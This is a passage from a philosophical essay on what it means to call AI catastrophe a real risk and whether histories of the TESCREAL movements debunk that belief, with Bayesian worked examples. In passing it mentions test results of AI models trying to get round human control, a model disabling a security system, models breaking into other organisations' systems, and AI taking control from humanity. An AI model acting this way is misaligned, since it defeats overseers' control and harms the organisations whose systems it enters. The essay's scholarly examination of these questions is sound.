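If risk is evidential probability, calling the risk of AI catastrophe real means that our evidence makes a catastrophe likely enough to worry about. This seems to be what most serious participants in the debate mean. Good evidence against the claim would include models passing tests that a dangerous model would fail, or a mistake in the main arguments for concern. Reaching 2100 safely would not refute it, just as the asteroid missing Earth will not show that 3.1% was the wrong figure in February 2025. Similarly, a catastrophe would not prove that LeCun had misjudged the evidence he had.

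If risk is credence, the claim that AI catastrophe is a real risk is trivially true, because many people are worried about it. A survey could refute the claim by finding that nobody was worried, but a discovery about AI could do so only by changing people's minds. This is a poor reading of the dispute between Yampolskiy and LeCun, since each can agree that the other is sincere.

On the relational account, AI poses a risk if it could damage something that people value. People value their lives and their control over their own affairs, so to deny the risk, a sceptic would have to show that no AI system will ever have the means to damage either. If the account also requires that somebody has noticed the threat, then the risk began only when people first worried about it, which is as implausible for AI as it was for the cattle at Hallandsås.

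The modal account gives most weight to near misses. A single set-up mistake was enough to turn a simulated attack into a real one, so on this account a break-in was high risk even before it happened. Extinction is a much more distant possibility if many safeguards would have to fail independently first, and evidence that they would have to would count against calling it high risk. But if a catastrophe is coming, the modal risk is already as high as it can be, and reassuring evidence today would not change that.

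The normic account may describe the disagreement best. Many sceptics think an AI catastrophe would need a special explanation, because people have controlled every earlier technology well enough to survive it. Many of those who worry think a good outcome would need one, since people would have built machines more capable than themselves without knowing how to make them safe. The two sides could agree that the probability of catastrophe is 5% and still disagree about which outcome would need explaining. A well-tested theory of why training reliably produces controllable systems would count heavily against the worried side, because any failure would then need a special explanation. Repeated failures in ordinary use, with no misconfiguration or other mishap to explain them, would count most against the sceptics.

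## Tracing AI risk to its origins: what debunking can and cannot show

Some critics of warnings about AI catastrophe concentrate on where the warnings came from. The best-known history of this kind is *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), by Gebru and Torres. Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist, and Émile P. Torres is a philosopher who spent ten years in the movement that the paper criticises. They ask why so many companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that could do any intellectual task a person can. They trace the goal to seven overlapping ideologies, whose initials make up the title:

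- transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to become more than human;
- Extropianism, a libertarian form of transhumanism from the late 1980s;
- singularitarianism, which expects machines to improve themselves until they surpass us;
- cosmism, which hopes our descendants will spread through the universe and remake it;
- Rationalism, a community devoted to better reasoning that formed around the website LessWrong;
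- effective altruism, which uses evidence and calculation to try to do the most good;
- longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future.

Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* follows the paper's history step by step. It begins with Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for improving the human stock by having the "fit" breed more and the "unfit" less. California forcibly sterilised people from 1909 to 1979. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. The first organised transhumanists founded the Extropy Institute in 1988, and their circle included Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later did much to spread the idea that AI might destroy humanity. The history also covers funding from the investor Peter Thiel, who gave more than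 $1.6 million to Yudkowsky's institute, and from companies belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent effective altruist, which put $500 million into Anthropic.

Gebru and Torres think the ideologies share their roots and many of their members, visions of both paradise and doom, discriminatory attitudes, and great influence in the technology industry, according to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary of their paper.

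Gebru and Torres argue that trying to build AGI is inherently unsafe, because a system meant to do everything has no defined job and so nobody can properly test it. They also say that companies use the language of "safety" to evade accountability for harm they are already doing, for example to underpaid workers who label data. Their complaint about warnings of extinction is therefore mainly political, and it could be correct even if the warnings were true.

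Much of the later criticism is of the same kind. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues that the thesis of existential risk "functions primarily as an ideological distraction" from surveillance and the concentration of computing power. Wallens (2026), in *The End of the World As We (Don’t) Know It*, argues that industrialists' warnings about rogue AI conceal reactionary aims. In an interview, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026), Gebru claims both that talk of existential risk is overblown and that "what is actually happening is regulatory capture", meaning that companies are shaping the rules to suit themselves. Only the first claim is about how dangerous AI is, since companies could lobby for self-serving rules whether or not the danger is real.

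Torres does argue elsewhere that the fear of extinction is unfounded, but does not base that argument on the fear's history. In *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?* (Truthdig, 2023), Torres objects that nobody has given a plausible account of how an AGI could kill everyone. When people reply that a superintelligence would find methods we can't imagine, Torres answers that this is an appeal to magic, and that magic might just as well spare us. Torres also rejects the argument that even a minute probability of extinction should weigh heavily given how much is at stake, because the same reasoning would give you a reason never to sneeze again if someone told you that your next sneeze might blow up the universe.

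The point about sneezing is a good objection to worrying about tiny probabilities, but not to an estimate of 5%. Our not knowing how a machine would kill people is only mildly reassuring, because in 1900 nobody could have explained how cigarettes would kill Walter.

Torres has also warned of AI disasters. Futurism quotes an earlier article in which Torres imagined a superintelligence, told to establish world peace, launching every nuclear weapon so that no one was left to fight. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (2025), Torres is "quite skeptical" of the usual predictions of doom. Yet in *The Media Is Failing Us* (2026), Torres thinks that humanity would probably die out if the companies built a superintelligence that shared the TESCREAL worldview, because that worldview holds that posthumans should succeed us.

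### From a history to a debunking argument

A history becomes a debunking argument when somebody uses it to show that a belief is unjustified. Korman, in *Debunking arguments*, finds such arguments in debates about morality, colour, religion and even chance. They all move from a claim about what explains a belief to a negative assessment of it. Kahane, in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, examines arguments that trace moral beliefs to evolution, but points out that the same form is familiar outside ethics. For AI it would go like this:

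1. People believe that AI may cause a catastrophe because the TESCREAL movements spread the idea.
2. Those movements would have spread it whether or not it was true.
3. So people are not justified in believing it.

Gebru and Torres's own conclusions don't depend on this argument, but a reader could easily take it from their history.

Naming the cause of a belief does not automatically discredit it. In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) gives the example of believing that a friend's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory is both the cause of the belief and a good reason for it. Similarly, someone may believe that AI is dangerous because she read Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. If she followed the arguments and they are sound, the book that caused her belief also gave her good reasons for it. To find out whether the arguments are sound, a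 critic would have to examine them directly.

White also imagines a party whose host admits only people who believe a certain claim. The host's policy explains why the guests are in the same room, but not why any of them believes the claim. Similarly, people who think AI might kill everyone are more likely to take jobs in AI safety. Agreement among people in the field is therefore weak evidence for that view, even if some of them have excellent reasons for holding it.

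The history also explains less about why people believe AI is dangerous than it may seem to. In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), Torres counts "effective accelerationists" as part of the bundle of ideologies, although they want faster AI development and largely think the existential risk is low. If the same ideologies produce both people who fear extinction and people who dismiss the risk, they can't by themselves explain the fear. They might explain the expectation, shared by both sides, that superintelligence is coming and will transform everything.

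Ozy Brennan, a rationalist writer, doubts that they share even that. Brennan told the news service that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen expects AI to change the world roughly as the internet did, whereas many safety advocates think it could kill everyone or make everyone immortal. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan asks whether the label is informative at all. The philosopher Seth Lazar calls the thesis "highly polemical" and says it leaves out other strands in the history of AI. Torres replied that whether something is polemical is a matter of opinion, and that a movement this dangerous is worth being upset about, but this doesn't answer the point about other strands. El Louadi, a critic of the warnings, traces the reasoning behind them to the statistician I. J. Good in 1965, more than 20 years before the first organised transhumanist group.

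The claim that the movements would have spread the idea anyway needs support too. Vavova's *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking* discusses the worry that we have no reason to think evolution would lead us to the truth about what is valuable. But lacking independent proof that a source is reliable is very different from having good reason to think it unreliable. Nobody can prove that their own way of thinking is reliable without using it. If the lack of such proof were enough to discredit a belief, it would discredit almost every belief, including the debunker's beliefs about history.

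So the debunker needs evidence that the movements' views don't respond to the facts, and there is some. Globaia notes that Yudkowsky once predicted that a singularity, the point at which self-improving machines transform the world, would come in 2025. But the superforecasters who thought AI would not win a mathematics gold medal until 2035 made the opposite mistake. We have to look at the predictions to learn who has been better at predicting AI, because we can't learn that from a history of eugenics.

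### Why "unjustified" does not mean "false"

Even if the debunker shows that people hold the belief for bad reasons, the belief may still be true. The philosopher Richard Joyce imagines a pill that makes anyone who takes it believe that Napoleon lost the Battle of Waterloo. If you discovered that your own belief came entirely from such a pill, you should stop trusting it until you had looked the battle up, even though Napoleon did lose. Inferring that a belief is false from its bad origin is called the genetic fallacy. Dismissing the danger of smoking because Nazi officials supported some of the early research would be an example.

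Kahane adds that evolutionary debunking assumes objectivism, the view that there are moral facts independent of our attitudes. If there were no such facts, evolution could not have led us away from them. Likewise, people's beliefs about the danger of AI can fail to track it only if there is something to track, whether a physical tendency or what the evidence really supports. So anyone who uses a debunking argument against belief in AI risk assumes that the risk is more than people's belief in it.

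Amia Srinivasan, a philosopher at Oxford, has argued that accidental origins do not by themselves discredit a belief, since a person may have been lucky enough to be brought up with reliable ways of thinking. She also thinks that a genealogy, a critical history of an idea, can show what effects the idea has and so whether we should keep using it. Gebru and Torres's paper is closer to this kind of genealogy than to debunking. They ask who gets money and who escapes blame when people talk about existential risk. If the talk does harm, that may be a good reason to talk differently, but it doesn't change what the machines will do.

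### From 1% to 10% and back again

A calculation shows how much a successful debunking should change someone's mind. Helen starts with a credence of 1% that AI will cause a catastrophe. She then learns that most experts agree the danger is serious. She thinks there was a 55% probability that they would agree if the catastrophe is really coming, and a 5% probability if it isn't. The experts' agreement is therefore 11 times as probable if there is a danger as if there is none. This number is the *likelihood ratio*, and Bayes' theorem tells Helen to multiply her odds by it:

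new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio = 1/99 × 11 = 1/9

Odds of 1 to 9 are a probability of 10%.

Helen then reads a history that convinces her the experts would have agreed just as readily if there were no danger, because of who taught them and who paid them. The likelihood ratio is now 55/55, or 1, so her odds go back to 1/99 and her credence to 1%. It does not fall to 0, because she has only lost a reason to believe in the danger. The experts' agreement would push her below 1% only if they were *less* likely to agree if the danger was real than if it was not.

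The history can weaken the experts' evidence without fully convincing her. Suppose she gives it a 50% probability of being right, and that if it is right, the experts had a 55% probability of agreeing whatever the truth. The probability that they would agree if there were no danger is then the average of 5% and 55%, which is 30%. The likelihood ratio falls to 55/30, or about 1.8, and her credence falls to 1.8%. A history that she only half believes therefore removes most of the effect of the experts' agreement. People who dismiss all debunking as the genetic fallacy overlook this strength.

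Suppose Helen also has results from tests in which AI models tried to get round human control, and she thinks these results are four times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't.

| What Helen takes into account | Likelihood ratio | Her credence |
|---|---|---|
| **Neither kind of evidence** | 1 | 1% |
| **Experts' agreement** | 11 | 10% |
| **Experts' agreement and test results** | 11 × 4 = 44 | 31% |
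| **Test results, after the agreement is debunked** | 4 | 3.9% |

If the history fully convinces her, her credence falls from 31% to 3.9%, which is still nearly four times the credence she started with.

Multiplying the two ratios assumes that these tests are not what led the experts to agree. If they were, Helen was counting some of the evidence twice, and 31% was too high from the start. The history might also affect how much weight the tests deserve. If she learns that the researchers ran hundreds of tests and published only the alarming ones, the ratio of 4 is too high as well. But other people, with their own funding and expectations, can repeat a test, which they can't do with an expert's hunch.

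### Debunking the reassuring side

The same arithmetic can raise a probability. Suppose Helen starts at 10%, and an AI company publishes a report that its models are safe. She thinks such a report is five times as probable if there is no danger, so her odds fall from 1/9 to 1/45 and her credence to 2.2%. Later she learns that the company would have published the same report whatever its tests had shown. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and she goes back to 10%. She has learnt nothing about the models, but on her evidence a catastrophe is now more than four times as probable as it was before she learnt this about the company. In the same way, a smoker in 1954 who discovered why the tobacco companies had published their reassuring statement should have become more worried.

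Andreessen is a suitable test case because his firm invests in AI companies and would presumably lose money if governments restricted them. In April 2026, after someone threw a petrol bomb at the gate of Sam Altman's house, Andreessen blamed "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult". If he would have dismissed the danger whether or not it was real, his confidence that AI is safe is hardly evidence that it is. But his financial interest doesn't show that he is wrong, any more than Bostrom's connection with the Extropians shows that Bostrom is wrong.

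Andreessen also has arguments, which we can judge without knowing what he owns. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sets them out as premises. He holds that claims about AI destroying humanity are untestable and self-contradictory, because they require a system clever enough to destroy the world yet so limited that a bug or a blindly followed rule could derail it. A contradiction would be a serious objection, but there doesn't seem to be one here. A system could be very good at achieving goals and still have the wrong goals, just as a brilliant accountant can be a fraudster. Andreessen is right that some predictions of doom are hard to test, but we can test claims about how present models behave. Even if his whole argument worked, it would show that the fear was "unfounded speculation", which is again a judgement about people's reasons, not about the machines.

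Commercial motives also encourage some alarming claims. Gebru says technology leaders are marketing their systems as "superintelligent". Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, notes that SpaceX's pitch to investors relied heavily on the claim that superintelligent systems are close. A company might therefore gain from calling its product frighteningly powerful, and also from calling it safe enough to sell. How much evidence either claim provides depends on whether the company would have made it even if it were false.

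People who speak against their own interest are usually better witnesses. Wallens treats former employees and chief executives together, but a wish for profit doesn't explain well why someone would resign from a very well-paid job and then criticise the company. Ideology might explain it better, though that claim would need evidence about the particular person.

Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, starts from the fact that most of our beliefs come from what other people tell us. We can't avoid asking who is biased, but it is suspicious if the answer is always the people we disagree with.

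### What debunking does to each kind of risk

If risk is chance, debunking a belief about it does not change it. A historian's book tracing beliefs about AI risk to Galton does not alter a trained model's tendency to disable a security system. The book might lead a government to change its policy, which could change the chance of a catastrophe, but a novel could have the same effect. Debunking also leaves modal risk unchanged, because where a belief came from does not affect how close the possible worlds in which AI kills people are to the actual world.

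If risk is evidential probability, debunking can change it, because facts about a source's reliability are themselves evidence. Debunking changed the risk in this way when Helen returned from 10% to 1%. Her 10% was not a mistake at the time, and neither was the asteroid's 3.1%.

The normic account gives a similar result without numbers. Before Helen reads the history, so many experts being wrong would need a special explanation. The history supplies one, so the fact that they would have to be wrong no longer counts strongly against the possibility that AI is safe. But the history doesn't make a catastrophe abnormal, because she still has no explanation of why AI would be safe.

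If risk is credence, it changes whenever people change their minds, for good reasons or bad. Maréchal describes the beliefs behind AGI as cult-like, and Andreessen calls the people who fear it a "cult." Readers may become less worried because they don't want to look like members of a cult. If risk were credence, this would make AI less risky, and a company could protect the public by ridiculing people who worry about AI.

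On the relational account, the effect of debunking depends on what people value. Torres points out that "existential risk" has two meanings. To most people it means human extinction. In the sense Bostrom introduced, it includes anything that would prevent humanity from reaching its full potential. Some longtermists take that potential to include a future with 10⁵⁸ digital people living in computer simulations. If Helen concludes from the history that she never had a good reason to want such a future, debunking removes the risk of losing it, because she no longer values what would be lost. But she still values her own life and her children's lives, so extinction is still a risk for her. Torres accepts that this risk would remain if the danger were real.

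Someone who accepts the recognition claim from the railway case would also have to accept that a debunking campaign could end the risk of extinction by persuading everyone to stop connecting AI with extinction, even if a machine was about to cause it. The cattle at Hallandsås are a good reason to reject that view.

### When experts' judgement is nearly all there is

A debunker can reply that Helen's case is too easy because she has test results. Nobody has seen an AI catastrophe, and Narayanan and Kapoor could find no frequencies or established theory behind the published probabilities. If the estimates rest on the judgement of a few connected groups, very little may support them once we set that judgement aside. Even Helen's original 1% may be unreliable, since she probably got it from articles and podcasts by the same people.

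There is evidence for this reply. *Whose Safety?* (2026) cites a description of AI safety researchers as a community with shared commitments, shared methods and overlapping sources of funding. Ten expert opinions, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would have a combined ratio of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, if the experts reached them independently, but only 2 if nine of the experts had copied the tenth.

The reply can also apply to people who have studied the arguments themselves. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds hardly any scholarly work that systematically develops a case against the existential-risk view, although critics often appear in the media. Perhaps there is no good case to develop. But if donors have funded decades of work on reasons to worry and much less on reasons not to, a careful reader will find more reasons to worry whatever the truth is. She can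 check every argument she finds and still not know which ones are missing. I think this is the debunker's best point, because White's observation that causes can be reasons does not answer it.

How much debunking weakens the case for AI risk depends on the claim. It greatly weakens the exact figures. Whether the probability of extinction is 0.5% or 5% depends almost entirely on judgement, and someone who distrusts the judges has little else to go on. Debunking has much less effect on claims about what existing models can do and have done. The Claude models that broke into other organisations' systems left transcripts, and those organisations don't need to take longtermists' word for what happened. The step from models that misbehave to models that take control from humanity falls between the two. The evidence for that step is still mostly arguments, so a history of who made them and who paid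 for the work matters more than it does for claims about existing models.

The expert judgement also comes from more than one source. Torres regrets that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have joined the "doomers", but both had spent decades building neural networks before that. They may have met the arguments through the movement, but they were well placed to notice if the arguments were bad. The 5% median came from a survey of AI researchers, not longtermists. Gebru and Torres accept that many people who work on AGI don't share the ideologies they describe.

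Setting aside every expert opinion does not show that the danger is small, and a person can reject the ideology and keep the concern. Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, criticise longtermist abstractions but say that their organisation, AlgorithmWatch, takes long-term risks from powerful AI seriously.

Gebru and Torres's main practical proposal is that researchers build systems for defined tasks, with safety procedures for each. This would make everyone less dependent on experts' judgement, because people can count how often a system with one job fails at it. Those counts would be evidence for readers who distrust Bostrom as well as those who distrust Andreessen, but much weaker evidence about a general system that somebody else builds anyway.
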